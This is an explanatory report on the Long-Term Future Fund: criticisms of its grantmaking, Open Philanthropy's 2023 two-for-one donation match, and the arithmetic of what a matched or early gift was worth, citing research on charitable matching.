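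The managers' main protection was to refuse risky applicants, and they did look for signs of dishonesty or recklessness. Refusal is less effective when there are several funders, because a project can go ahead if the most optimistic one says yes, even if the others have good reasons to refuse. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Zhang said that other grantmakers or private donors had later paid for many of the worrying projects he knew the LTFF had rejected. This counts in favour of his colleagues' caution, though it rests on his own account. The managers were less well prepared to protect sensitive information. One thought the team was reasonably discreet but said it had no procedures or software that could reliably prevent a leak.

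Centralisation was another drawback, because the mistakes of a few managers affect all the money in a pooled fund. The fund replied that the field already had one dominant funder, Open Philanthropy, and that a second funder with its own judgement would make the field less centralised. A gift to the LTFF spreads decisions more widely if the money would otherwise have gone to a larger institution, but concentrates them if the donor would have chosen projects personally. The drawbacks of pooling were greatest for donors with good contacts in the field.

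Zhang and Parikh also worried that the fund subsidised a community of people living on small grants, some of whom might do more good in a technology, policy or academic job. This objection is serious because these people had good alternatives. Zhang advised rejected applicants to consider earning money to donate, since he thought they probably had some of the highest earning potential in the world. When such a person spends a year on independent research, the fund pays a stipend and the field loses whatever else that person would have done.

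In reply, the fund argued that early grants let people test whether they suit a field before they seek larger sums elsewhere, and that some promising work has no employer to pay for it. Parikh took the objection seriously, and said in November that he might spend the next four months comparing the fund's small grants with what established organisations would do with the same money. He also thought larger grants would take much less work per dollar to evaluate.

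Outside critics could point to individual failures. *Review of past grants* followed up a $100,000 grant made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games, which was to make and market a video game explaining the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the author could find no mention of the game online. A fund that accepts many failures in the hope of a few great successes will have cases like this, so a single one is little evidence about the average grant. The review's broader complaint was that EA Funds reported what it had paid for but rarely the results. Zhang conceded a similar point in August 2023, saying that the fund had not kept good track of harmful grants and could not name its ten worst. At the time, the fund was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants.

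### Slow answers

Applicants complained most about delay. The Long-Term Future Fund's website promised a decision within eight weeks, and typically in four, but the average was about two months. One critic wrote in the fund's question-and-answer session that the average must include many easy cases, and that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the deadline to find out what was happening. He argued that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should give elsewhere if the fund could not manage the basics.

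Zhang called this "very fair" and recommended Manifund to donors who cared about speed. Parikh did not think it was fair, and said he had heard the same complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He pointed out that the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13M in grants between January 2022 and April 2023, mostly with part-time staff and during the aftermath of FTX's collapse. An experienced charity fundraiser guessed that even a two-month wait was shorter than at 80% of foundations. The critic answered that he was holding the fund to its own promise, and that other funders' delays did not excuse breaking it.

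They were partly talking about different things. It is hard to tell whether the fund was slow compared with other grantmakers, because the others published little. But it clearly took longer to answer applicants than it had told them to expect, and Parikh and Zhang agreed that it should set more accurate expectations. Someone deciding whether to accept a job may need a reliable reply date more than an early one.

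The workload explains much of the delay. Habryka estimated that the fund had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, which works out to about a dozen applications a week for each full-time worker. Experienced people also kept leaving. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* names five managers who had left since mid-2020, generally to focus on their other work. One defender of the fund said it would have managed well if the number of grants had not grown about fivefold in a year or two. Another participant thought that was long enough to adapt, for example by automating reminders about deadlines. Zhang replied that the fund already had automatic reminders, but that once people had ignored one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next.

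The managers were holding some applications while they waited for money, and more donations would have removed that cause of delay but not the others. Zhang hoped that new guest managers and a full-time chair would help, and one participant suggested going back to fixed application rounds if the fund could not hire a chair. *EA meta funding landscape report* criticised EA Funds among others, and in a comment on it, a respondent for EA Funds again conceded that its evaluation was slower than it wanted but maintained that comparable funds were slower still.

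### Money within a social circle

A former manager of the fund commented on Bergal's farewell post in 2023 that she had decided not to return, partly because she had grown sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision. She had left because of her work on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. She wrote that the managers had little time or training but a fair amount of power. She thought the fund had recruited them from too narrow a group and should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

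Data on applicants fit her description. The fund had an open application form, but in roughly 200 applications that one manager looked through, 50% to 60% of the applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, including its events and personal contacts. Another 10% to 15% had come through training programmes such as SERI MATS, and fewer than 5% through an online search. These figures cover only applicants, so they cannot show whether the managers favoured people they knew.

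The fund's defence was that in a small, technical field, the people who can judge the work will often know those who do it. Managers could step aside when they had a conflict of interest, and Zhang said he would probably do so if an organisation that a reader had asked about applied. Stepping aside deals with a close tie to a particular applicant, but not with the broader problem of managers and applicants sharing friends, events and assumptions. Some on the team wanted to bring in a wider range of people. One hoped for more applications from outside western Europe and the English-speaking countries, and another wanted to help academics enter alignment research without having to join the effective altruism movement.

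### Could the grants make AI more dangerous?

The most radical objection came from the LessWrong user sapphire, who claimed they would have sent the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety was really a front for making AI systems more capable. With the match, a gift of that size would have brought in $900,000 to $1.2M, nearly the amount Habryka thought would do the most good. Sapphire also pointed to ties between people named in the appeal and AI companies such as Anthropic.

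Zhang doubted that anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% confident that a particular action would turn out well for the long-term future. A safety technique, for example, might make a model more useful and so speed up its development, or reassure a company enough that it took greater risks. He argued for acting anyway because each grant is like tossing a coin slightly weighted towards a good result, and over many independent tosses the good results should outweigh the bad ones. But he also listed weaknesses in this argument: one disastrous grant could cancel out all the good ones, grants that shared a mistaken assumption could fail together, and there might be too few grants for the slight advantage to show.

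He also thought the community around the fund had very likely helped cause some of the worst advances in AI capabilities of the previous decade. His example was DeepMind, whose founders were worried about AI safety and had been introduced to their first investor by a prominent safety advocate. Another participant replied that such harm had come from people who set out to build more capable systems, and almost none of it from safety research.

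Chan agreed with that participant. The one exception he could think of was applied work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and had helped make language models commercially useful. He guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective at reaching it as research that helps by accident, so safety work should do far more for safety than for capabilities. He also knew people who were applying to Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a job somewhere near safety and could find nothing else. He thought more researchers would end up in such jobs if the LTFF had no money.

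That argument is strongest for the people at the top of the list, who would do safety research at once if someone paid them. Zhang accepted it for the grants that the fund could then afford, but he expected it to weaken if the fund lowered its bar, because more of the money would then go to training people early in their careers, some of whom would later work on capabilities. He still considered those grants worthwhile. None of the participants had data on where past grantees had gone, so a donor's position depended on how much they trusted the managers to notice the danger.

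### An outside evaluation

Zhang estimated that, per dollar, the LTFF's marginal grants were at least as good as those of any other large longtermist funder, and noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's while the funding bar was unusually high. He said these comparisons lacked rigour. Open Philanthropy stated in *EA Funds organisational update* that donors should not necessarily read its match as a strong endorsement, though its experience suggested that the fund had reasonable processes.

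Giving What We Can published a more independent check at the end of the year, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). The donation site wanted to know which charity evaluators and grantmakers it could rely on for its own recommendations. For each one, its researchers asked for information, drew up the questions on which their decision would depend, and sent these to the organisation for comment. They then investigated until they felt able to justify a conclusion. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence.

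They named the LTFF one of their top-rated funds and gave it half the budget of a new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. They found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more funding, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors. They also found that it needed to answer applicants faster and to keep fuller, more varied and better records of its reasons for making grants. They attributed both problems mainly to applications growing faster than the fund's capacity to handle them.

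The other half of the budget went to the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, found that Longview made fewer and larger grants, mostly to established organisations, and that its processes needed less improvement. The LTFF supported more AI work and more individuals, and was more likely to fund projects that nobody else would. Before the evaluation, Townsend suspected that some of the LTFF's small grants were more cost-effective than Longview's typical ones, but he no longer thought so afterwards. He found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar.

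The evaluation gives the LTFF limited support. The researchers found its procedures sound enough, but their main reasons for recommending it did not include an estimate of how much good its grants had done. Townsend acknowledged that his team had little specialist knowledge of catastrophic risks, where even experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. He also disclosed that Giving What We Can, Longview and EA Funds were all part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can was a more independent judge than the fund's managers, but because of this connection it was not fully independent.

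Its verdict applied only to the fund as it was in 2023. EA Funds launched a successor in August 2026, and Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page said the earlier conclusion did not carry over because the new fund had a different team and a slightly different purpose. The new fund will probably not have its own evaluation until early 2027.

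## What did Open Philanthropy offer, and why a match instead of a grant?

Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar donated to the LTFF or the EAIF, up to $3.5M for each fund. The offer began on 2 August 2023, when Parikh published *EA Funds organisational update*, and ran for six months, to about the end of January 2024. The first $1.75M donated to a fund would use up its $3.5M, and later gifts would not be matched.

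Until then, Open Philanthropy had given the two funds fixed grants. It makes most of its grants through Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records $3,370,000 in May 2023, three months before the match, for the funds' grants and operating costs. Good Ventures lists another $3,150,000 from that February, including $150,000 for operating costs.

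The fixed grants therefore came to about $6.5M in the first half of 2023. Under the match, the funds had to raise money from other donors before they could receive any from Open Philanthropy. The match could bring in $7M over the following six months, but only if donors filled both caps. If donors gave only what Parikh expected without special effort, Open Philanthropy would pay about $2.2M, roughly a third of what it had just given.

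### Conditions and exclusions

The match depended on several conditions, which the announcement did not list but described as signs that the funds were still working much as they had before. Parikh expected to meet them and promised to tell donors if something changed. Open Philanthropy had reason to want this protection, since both funds were about to replace their chairs and it had based its offer on what it knew of the outgoing ones. The conditions also limited the independence that the match was meant to encourage, because a fund that started doing something very different might have lost the money.

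Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from the field's largest donors. It excluded funders who gave more than $5M a year to the LTFF and the EAIF combined, or who seemed to give more than $20M a year to effective altruism, longtermism and work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The funds could still accept unmatched gifts from these donors. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's longtermist work on community growth, explained that matching such gifts could make the funds more dependent on existing major donors, "which goes against our intent".

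Bergal and colleagues described the match as being for small donors, but these limits would have allowed a gift of several hundred thousand dollars. A single donor who gave little elsewhere could have claimed the whole match by donating $3.5M, split equally between the funds, which would have exhausted both caps without reaching the $5M limit. Tallinn gave the two funds about $2.8M in 2021. Whether a donor like him qualified would have depended on how much Open Philanthropy thought he gave to the wider field.

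Open Philanthropy said it might keep matching donations after the six months, plausibly at a lower rate, since the funds would by then have had more time to find other supporters. One reader of the *EA Funds organisational update* saw no harm in a longer match and thought even 50 cents for each dollar would be great.

### Relying on other people's judgement

In a section she wrote for the announcement, Zabel explained that Open Philanthropy wanted to make the funds less dependent on its opinion of them, while giving them time to build relationships with other donors and keep supporting strong applicants. The match would "amplify the impact" of people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the funds and thought them good places to give.

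With a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would have had to decide for itself how much each fund deserved. Under the match, it set only the rate and the maximum, and other donors determined the amount by how much they gave. If they gave nothing, Open Philanthropy would give nothing either.

Zabel did not want readers to take the match as a strong endorsement, "especially going forwards". The funds had often supported projects that Open Philanthropy's staff thought valuable but had not come across. Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers in its field in case they noticed something it had missed, but it also wanted to save money for the projects it rated most highly. Zabel said the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, so the match probably did not increase its total spending on the field.

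The match reduced the funds' dependence on Open Philanthropy's judgement more than their dependence on its money. Open Philanthropy would supply about 67% of the money raised this way. In 2022 it had supplied less than half of the LTFF's funding but 84% of the EAIF's, according to the appeal that Linch (2023) wrote with Parikh. A successful match could therefore raise Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding for half a year. The appeal presented matching as an intermediate step towards the funds having their own donor base.

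### Why EA Funds wanted more distance

Parikh wrote that he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener on a visibly independent grantmaker since the FTX Future Fund closed. Earlier in 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff proposed some steps toward this to Parikh, then worked closely with him on the details. The plan included the match and the departure of the two fund chairs, who both worked at Open Philanthropy. Zabel, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures, had been meeting Parikh regularly to advise him. Parikh would now meet a board member who didn't work at Open Philanthropy instead.

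Parikh hoped the changes would help people who ran small and medium-sized projects. They needed another funder to apply to if Open Philanthropy turned them down, and they might hesitate to criticise Open Philanthropy publicly if they thought that funder shared its staff and depended on its money. He thought more open disagreement would be good for Open Philanthropy too.

The same worry existed inside EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had placed few restrictions on its grants, and as an organisation it knew little about the funds' day-to-day work. Yet some managers thought they should give its views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds believed necessary. The managers were deferring without being told to, so removing formal restrictions would not have solved the problem.

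Zhang said this had affected the LTFF's grants in two ways. In 2021 and 2022, the fund had to some degree tried to keep its bar close to Open Philanthropy's. It had also spent less effort evaluating organisations that already had Open Philanthropy money. Zhang said in the fund's question-and-answer session that he thought Open Philanthropy did not want to support an organisation both directly and through the LTFF. He hoped the change to matching would remove this restriction, and he planned to let Open Philanthropy's judgements influence his thinking less.

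It was less clear that the separation would bring new views into grantmaking, although Parikh had listed this benefit first. When a reader asked how EA Funds would achieve it, Parikh answered that the managers would choose whatever grants seemed most cost-effective to them, without deliberately choosing ones that Open Philanthropy disliked. He expected this to lead to some different decisions. In a footnote to their appeal, Linch and calebp said that they did not expect a substantial change in worldview, only a somewhat lower risk of repeating Open Philanthropy's mistakes. Even that modest benefit could matter to an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had wrongly rejected.

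Both organisations also wanted to protect their reputations. If the LTFF made an embarrassing grant, people could blame Open Philanthropy, which had paid for part of it and employed the fund's chair. People could also blame the LTFF for something Open Philanthropy did. One long-time donor commented under the announcement that the LTFF and the EAIF looked like a "slush fund" through which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures gave money to their friends. The donor later added that this impression might be outdated or unfair to the LTFF, but still hoped the separation would change it.

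Parikh expected that under the new arrangement EA Funds would have to spend much more of its time raising money. He thought that both funds would probably have to reject promising applications, including some that would meet other funders' standards. He was also unsure who would now pay the operating costs of about $700,000 a year. He told a reader that EA Funds might charge the funds themselves, raise the money separately, or approach a few private donors.

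### How the match changed the effect of a donation

EA Funds told donors that the match made their gifts less fungible. A gift is fungible to the extent that it leads another donor to give the recipient less.

Suppose a fund wants $900,000. Small donors give $300,000, and a large funder provides the other $600,000. Then a new donor gives $10,000. The large funder reduces its grant to $590,000 and spends the other $10,000 on something else. The fund still has $900,000. The new donor meant to support the fund but has in effect paid for one of the large funder's other projects.

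Suppose the large funder instead offers a 2:1 match. The small donors' $300,000 again brings in $600,000, so the fund starts with the same $900,000. But now the new donor's $10,000 leads the large funder to add $20,000, and the fund ends up with $930,000.

| | Small donors | Large funder | Fund's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new gift, under either arrangement | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
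| After a $10,000 gift, if the large funder tops up to a target | $310,000 | $590,000 | $900,000 |
| After a $10,000 gift, with a 2:1 match | $310,000 | $620,000 | $930,000 |

Under the match, Open Philanthropy gives two dollars more for each new dollar from other donors. Linch wrote that under the old system, an extra dollar raised "could" have cut Open Philanthropy's grant by a dollar, but a reduction that large was not certain. A grant that has already been paid does not shrink when somebody else donates. Any reduction comes when the funder decides on its next grant, and it may be smaller than the donation. If the funder gives 50 cents less for every dollar that others give, the fund still gains 50 cents.

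Open Philanthropy's past grants give mixed evidence about how far it did this. Its grant at the end of 2021 looks like it was meant to fill a gap, because together with Tallinn's it came to exactly $4M. In February 2023, it gave exactly $3M for the two funds' grants, plus the $150,000 for operating costs. The round sum suggests that Open Philanthropy decided how much to spend rather than calculating what other donors had left unfunded, though it may still have taken their gifts into account before rounding.

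The match dealt with the problem only for six months and only below the cap. In the longer term, other donors were meant to replace Open Philanthropy, which would have less reason to support the funds the more they raised. But donors could foresee this, and in the meantime they knew how much Open Philanthropy would add to their gifts. According to Linch and calebp, Open Philanthropy also wanted people to have clearly non-fungible ways to give.

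### Was the match an exit grant?

A forum user named MichaelStJules proposed a less flattering explanation for the match in a comment on the August appeal. Parikh had argued that Open Philanthropy's large past grants, and its decision to offer a match, were some evidence that it rated donations to the funds above its own other uses for the money. MichaelStJules replied the next day that Open Philanthropy also wanted to give the funds less in future. He compared the match to the large final grant with which Open Philanthropy spun off its criminal justice reform work after, in his account, deciding it no longer met its bar. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants, and he thought it quite plausible that the two funds now fell below it. He admitted he knew few of the details.

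He also suggested that Open Philanthropy might want to leave even if the funds met the bar. It could assess its own grants directly, but it had to trust EA Funds to apply a similar standard. The chairs would also have more time for their jobs at Open Philanthropy once they left EA Funds.

Several parts of the arrangement are consistent with Open Philanthropy planning an exit. MichaelStJules had asked whether EA Funds was pushing for the change, and the announcement showed that Open Philanthropy had made the first approach. The offer had an end date, and any further matching was likely to be less generous. Zabel declined to endorse the funds strongly and wanted to save money for the projects Open Philanthropy liked best, as one would expect from a funder preparing to leave.

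The fixed grants fit less well with the claim that the funds had fallen below the bar. Open Philanthropy had set its new bar by January 2023, yet it gave the two funds $6.5M in February and May, before it started to withdraw. It may have planned some of this money earlier, or wanted to help the funds through a difficult year.

EA Funds' figures suggest that some of the EAIF's spending would have met Open Philanthropy's bar and some would not. The fund's target of $800,000 a month was EA Funds' unchecked estimate of the spending that met the bar. That was about three-quarters of the nearly $1.1M a month that the EAIF had paid out in 2022. If the estimate was roughly right, Open Philanthropy could have thought well of the fund overall and still preferred to choose the grants itself.

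The point about staff time is weak. Open Philanthropy's employees had volunteered for EA Funds, so their departure may have freed few of their paid hours. Open Philanthropy also had too few grantmakers to handle the LTFF's applications itself.

EA Funds did not reply directly to MichaelStJules's theory. Its public explanation remained the one in the announcement, that both organisations wanted an independent funder and that the match would help EA Funds through the change. That explanation is compatible with much of what he said, because Open Philanthropy could want another grantmaker in the field and also think its own next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

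Open Philanthropy's later grants are better evidence of its intentions. In December 2023, it made two grants to EA Funds totaling $5,026,513, for operating costs and for the LTFF and EAIF to give away. Most of this money was probably the match rather than new support. By 21 December, the LTFF had earned its full $3.5M in matching funds and the EAIF had earned $1.3M, which would leave about $227,000 for operating costs. This is an inference from the amounts, because the grant description does not mention the match.

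After that, Open Philanthropy's support narrowed. Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025) records $602,000 in January 2025 for operating expenses alone, mainly the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics. That spring, EA Funds announced that it would rejoin the Centre for Effective Altruism. Caleb, Zach and Oscar wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that Open Philanthropy did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking. They did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future, but they expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying operating costs through the merged organisation.

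MichaelStJules was therefore right that Open Philanthropy was phasing out its funding for the LTFF's grants. His suggestion that it thought the grants too weak is harder to reconcile with the operating support. Someone has to check, approve and pay every grant, and Open Philanthropy would have had little reason to cover that cost for a fund whose grants it considered a poor use of money. The support covered all four of EA Funds' funds, so it doesn't show particular confidence in the LTFF. But the LTFF and the EAIF accounted for the vast majority of the operating costs in 2023, and the 2025 money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on global catastrophic risks.

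On balance, the later grants fit Zabel's account better. Open Philanthropy wanted the funds to continue, but wanted other people to decide whether the funds' grants deserved money. The LTFF continued for about three years after the match began, and still had about $3.7M to distribute when it closed in 2026. EA Funds attributed the closure to the managers' other opportunities, the legal difficulties of some grants and the arrival of new funders. It did not mention the loss of Open Philanthropy's money.

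## How much was a matched donation worth, and was it urgent?

While the match lasted, a $100 donation to the LTFF brought the fund $300. When a donor on Manifund called the match "too good of a deal", Zhang replied that he was reasonably confident Open Philanthropy would not have given the fund the matching money without the public donations. But he warned that a matched donation could do much less than three times as much good as an unmatched one. The matching money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for other longtermist grants, so the match was worth less to donors who valued those grants more highly.

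### Putting a number on it

Suppose a donor values one more dollar for the LTFF at 1 and a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants at *r*. A $1 gift adds $3 to the fund and takes $2 away from the other grants, so it is worth 3 − 2*r*, or 1 + 2(1 − *r*). The 1 is the value of the donor's own dollar, and 2(1 − *r*) is the value of moving two of Open Philanthropy's dollars to the LTFF.

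Zhang calculated the value of the match for two cases in a comment under the appeal by Linch and calebp. If a donor thinks Open Philanthropy's dollar does 90% as much good as the LTFF's, the match multiplies the value of the gift by only 1.2, compared with 2.8 if the donor thinks it does 10% as much good.

| Value of an Open Philanthropy dollar (*r*) | Gain to the LTFF from a $100 gift | Loss to other grants, in LTFF dollars | Net worth of the gift |
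|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $300 | $20 | $280 |
| 0.5 | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| 0.9 | $300 | $180 | $120 |
| 1 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| 1.25 | $300 | $250 | $50 |
| 1.5 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

A donation gains the full threefold value only if *r* is zero, which means the donor sees no value in Open Philanthropy's other grants. Few people who wanted to support the LTFF are likely to have believed that, since the two funders worked on the same problems. If *r* is above 1, the match makes the gift worth less than its face value, and if *r* is above 1.5, the gift does net harm. A donor who rated Open Philanthropy's grants that highly should have looked for something similar to support instead. Once the cap is reached, further donations don't change what Open Philanthropy gives, so $100 is worth $100 whatever the value of *r*.

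EA Funds gave donors conflicting hints about *r*. In the appeal, it guessed that the funds' past grants were of "similar ex-ante quality" to Open Philanthropy's in AI safety and community building, given what was known at the time of each grant, but it called this a pretty loose statement in a footnote. Taken literally, the guess puts *r* near 1, which means the match adds almost nothing. But *r* depends on the value of marginal grants rather than average ones, and Zhang rated the LTFF's marginal grants above Open Philanthropy's while the LTFF's bar was so high. On that view, *r* was below 1 in August and rose as the LTFF raised more money and funded lower-ranked applications.

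A matched donation's worth also depended on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. MichaelStJules asked whether it would have gone to another project or been held for a better opportunity, and Parikh didn't have a great sense of the answer. Since Open Philanthropy planned to spend its capital over decades, the grant displaced by the match might have been years away. A donor who can't settle on a value can use an average, because the formula is linear. Someone who thinks 0.5 and 1 are equally likely would count the match as multiplying the gift by 1.5.

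Zhang also raised a problem about cooperation. Suppose Alice thinks her dollars do ten times as much good as Bob's, and Bob thinks the opposite. Each could gain, in their own view, from getting the other's money, but if they know each other well and work together on other things, they should be able to find a better arrangement. This seems a weak objection to using the match, since Open Philanthropy had proposed it. It is a better reason to be modest about *r*, because a donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's grants are nearly worthless is disagreeing with people who have studied them closely.

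### Did each gift really bring in $2?

Zhang was right to be confident about the 2:1 ratio for donors as a group, but for a single donor it also mattered whether other people would give enough to reach the matching cap anyway.

If a donor gives $10,000 in September and the LTFF reaches its matching cap in December, the gift adds $10,000 to the fund's total, not $30,000. Without it, the fund would have had $20,000 of matching money left in December, and other donors would have claimed that with their next $10,000. Open Philanthropy would have paid $3.5M either way, so the September gift only brought the matching money forward by a few months.

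If *c* is the chance that others will fill the cap before the deadline, the expected multiplier becomes 1 + 2(1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). With both *c* and *r* at 0.5, it is 1.5. The LTFF reached its cap almost six weeks before the deadline, so an individual gift probably had little effect on how much Open Philanthropy paid. Donors in August could not have known this, and the large funding gap described in the appeal gave them some reason to expect the opposite.

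The EAIF was far below its cap in December, so a gift there still brought in new money. Zhang suggested that donors who were fairly indifferent between the two funds, but preferred both to Open Philanthropy's marginal grant, might now choose the EAIF. By the same arithmetic, if a dollar for the EAIF is worth *e* LTFF dollars, a matched gift to the EAIF is worth 3*e* − 2*r*, compared with 1 for an unmatched gift to the LTFF. With *r* at 0.5, the EAIF is the better choice if *e* is above about 0.67. With *r* at 0.9, *e* has to be above about 0.93, so the match hardly affects the decision.

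### How urgent was "right now"?

According to the appeal's title, the funds were unusually short of money "right now". A reader asked whether that meant $100 that day would be worth $105 in a week, or in a month. Parikh guessed that $100 was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. He called these numbers mostly a gut impression.

A matched $100 puts $300 in the fund, so without the match a donor has to give $300 to add the same amount. Of the $250 difference between $100 and $350, $200 makes up for the missing match and only $50 for the six months' delay. Parikh was saying that $300 reaching the fund in August was as useful as $420 reaching it in late November or $350 in late February.

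This is odd because the premium for waiting six months (17%) is less than half the premium for waiting three (40%). If the 40% rate had continued for a second quarter, the six-month figure would have been $588. One possible reason is that Parikh expected large donors later in the year and more gifts in December, which would make an extra dollar least useful around then and more useful again by February. He may also not have compared the two guesses.

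His figures measured how useful donations were to the fund, not their value to the world, as he confirmed when readers asked. How much a donor lost by missing the match depends on *r*. Someone who put *r* at 0.5 would have needed to give about $233 six months later to do as much good as giving $100 in August. The figure falls to $140 if *r* is 0.9, and to $117 if *r* is 1, where the match is worth nothing.

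Tyler Maule, a forum user, thought the three-month figure was implausible, pointing out that 40% a quarter is 160% a year. That is simple interest. Compounded, 40% a quarter turns $100 into $384 in a year, a rise of 284%. Maule argued that if money now were worth so much more than money later, regular donors would bring their gifts forward or take out a loan.

He proposed two ways for the fund itself to do so. Many of its planned grants were salaries or stipends lasting 6 to 12 months. The managers could pay half now and the rest after three months, once the large donors had given, and so start more projects with the same cash. The fund could also borrow, and $300,000 seemed a reasonable loan if it expected $3M to $6M by the end of the year. Maule offered, in effect, to make such a loan himself. He would donate to the LTFF immediately if it would pass on 120% of the sum to the Animal Welfare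 Fund in December. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might have to leave his money out of the match, since claiming $2 for every dollar of a loan would be an abuse.

### What the managers answered

Daniel Eth, a guest manager, explained that the 40% referred to the value of the fund's next grant, which Parikh estimated was about 40% higher per dollar in August than it would be a few months later. More money would let the fund support more people. The figure did not describe any one grantee's impatience, since hardly anyone would choose $10,000 today over $14,000 in three months. Eth added that the obvious first step towards getting someone to act differently was to tell donors about the shortage, which the fund had just done.

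Zhang objected that instalments would hurt grantees. Independent research on a 12-month grant was already hard, and with only three months' money many people would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire staff, and it might not even be possible to pay a graduate student for part of a semester. Maule accepted that paying in full was better for each grantee, but he would rather fund 14 researchers in instalments than 10 of similar quality in full up front. He was surprised that the LTFF disagreed.

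If the 40% figure was right, his argument was good. Paying in instalments would have to reduce each grant's value by more than a quarter before funding 10 researchers was better than funding 14. Zhang's examples suggest this could happen to some grants, but hardly to all. The stronger objection is that the second instalment was uncertain. Less than a year earlier, the FTX Future Fund had left grantees with promises it could not keep, so a researcher would have had good reason to doubt a grant that depended on future donations.

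Zhang was also comparing $100,000 that the fund had now with $140,000 that a donor was privately considering giving later, which was not the comparison Maule had in mind. The fund couldn't plan around money it did not know about. If such a gift had a 71% chance of arriving, it would be worth about $100,000 on average, even if the fund had no urgent need for money. Maule replied that he understood preferring real dollars to hypothetical ones, but that this was "very different" from the question Parikh had answered.

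Zhang was willing to do much of what Maule wanted if donors made firm promises. He gave the example of a donor who, for tax reasons, could give either $20,000 now or $28,000 in January, and would commit in writing to the January gift. The fund could probably borrow against that promise at much less than 40%, or make grants conditional on it. He invited anyone considering a gift of more than about $50,000 to discuss the timing. He also called Maule's offer a great option to have, and planned to return to it if the fund was still badly short on 20 September, had firmer promises for December and could not find a cheaper lender.

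Borrowing against donations that nobody had promised was riskier. Zhang pointed out that if the fund was right to expect $3M to $6M by the end of the year, it should also expect the August appeal to work. If the appeal failed, he would have to lower his December forecast too, so the fund would have a greater need for a loan but less reason to think it could repay one.

### How the appeal changed the answer

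The same reasoning made Zhang reluctant to give any figure for urgency. He first imagined that the fund had operated on about $100,000 a month and made no appeal until an ordinary fundraising post in November. In that case he would have preferred $10,000 in early September to $20,000 in December, a steeper rate than Parikh's. The fund would have had so little money in September that each extra dollar would have gone to one of the best applications, whereas in December it would have added to the year-end gifts. But the fund had already made its appeal, so donors who could easily afford to give early would fill some of the gap, and Zhang said this left him "pretty confused".

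An early gift was more urgent if other donors were all waiting for someone else to give than if they were going to cover half the gap. Its urgency also depended on how long the shortage would last. Zhang thought early money was more valuable if funding would soon recover, because it would keep good projects going until then. If $100,000 a month became normal, the fund would have to consider shrinking or closing. Even then, he saw one argument for giving early: another grantmaker could take months to replace the fund, which could support good projects in the meantime.

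Some donors responded as Maule had predicted. One set up a recurring donation on the day of the appeal, then decided that the funds were too pressed for time and gave $13,300 at once instead. By 13 September, Zhang thought other regular donors had probably brought their gifts forward too. He no longer considered either fund very short of money for the next six months, though both could still use more. Parikh's 40% may have been about right for the last days of August, but it could not have stayed right for long, because early gifts relieved the worst of the shortage and made later ones less urgent.

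### Do matches make people give more?

The calculations so far assume that the match didn't change how much the donor gave. But Open Philanthropy also hoped to encourage other people to support the funds, and a match could have done additional good by persuading them to give more. Fundraisers widely believe that matches increase giving and that more generous matches increase it further, and economists have tested both beliefs.

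The best-known test is Karlan and List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). In August 2005, an American civil liberties organisation wrote to 50,083 people who had given to it before. A random third received an ordinary letter. For the others, the letter also said that a fellow member would match their gift with $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar. The researchers also varied the maximum size of the match and the example gift in the letter, but neither made a meaningful difference. They counted donations over the next month.

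| Offer | Share who gave | Donors' own money per letter | Total per letter, including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 for each $1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 for each $1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Taken together, the match offers raised the share of people who gave by 22% and the amount donors gave per letter, before matching, by 19%. The average gift stayed at about $45, so the extra money came from more people giving. Matching each dollar with $2 or $3 instead of $1 had no detectable effect on donors' giving. The charity still received more at the higher ratios, but only because the matching donor paid more.

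The finding about match ratios is imprecise. The $2 offer brought in 9 cents more per letter than the $1 offer, with a margin of error from about 14 cents less to 32 cents more. Karlan and List cannot exclude a gain of up to a third from doubling the match, but their results make it unlikely that donors respond in proportion to the ratio. The effect of having any match also varied with the setting. A match raised giving to this liberal organisation by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but made almost no difference in states that had voted for John Kerry.

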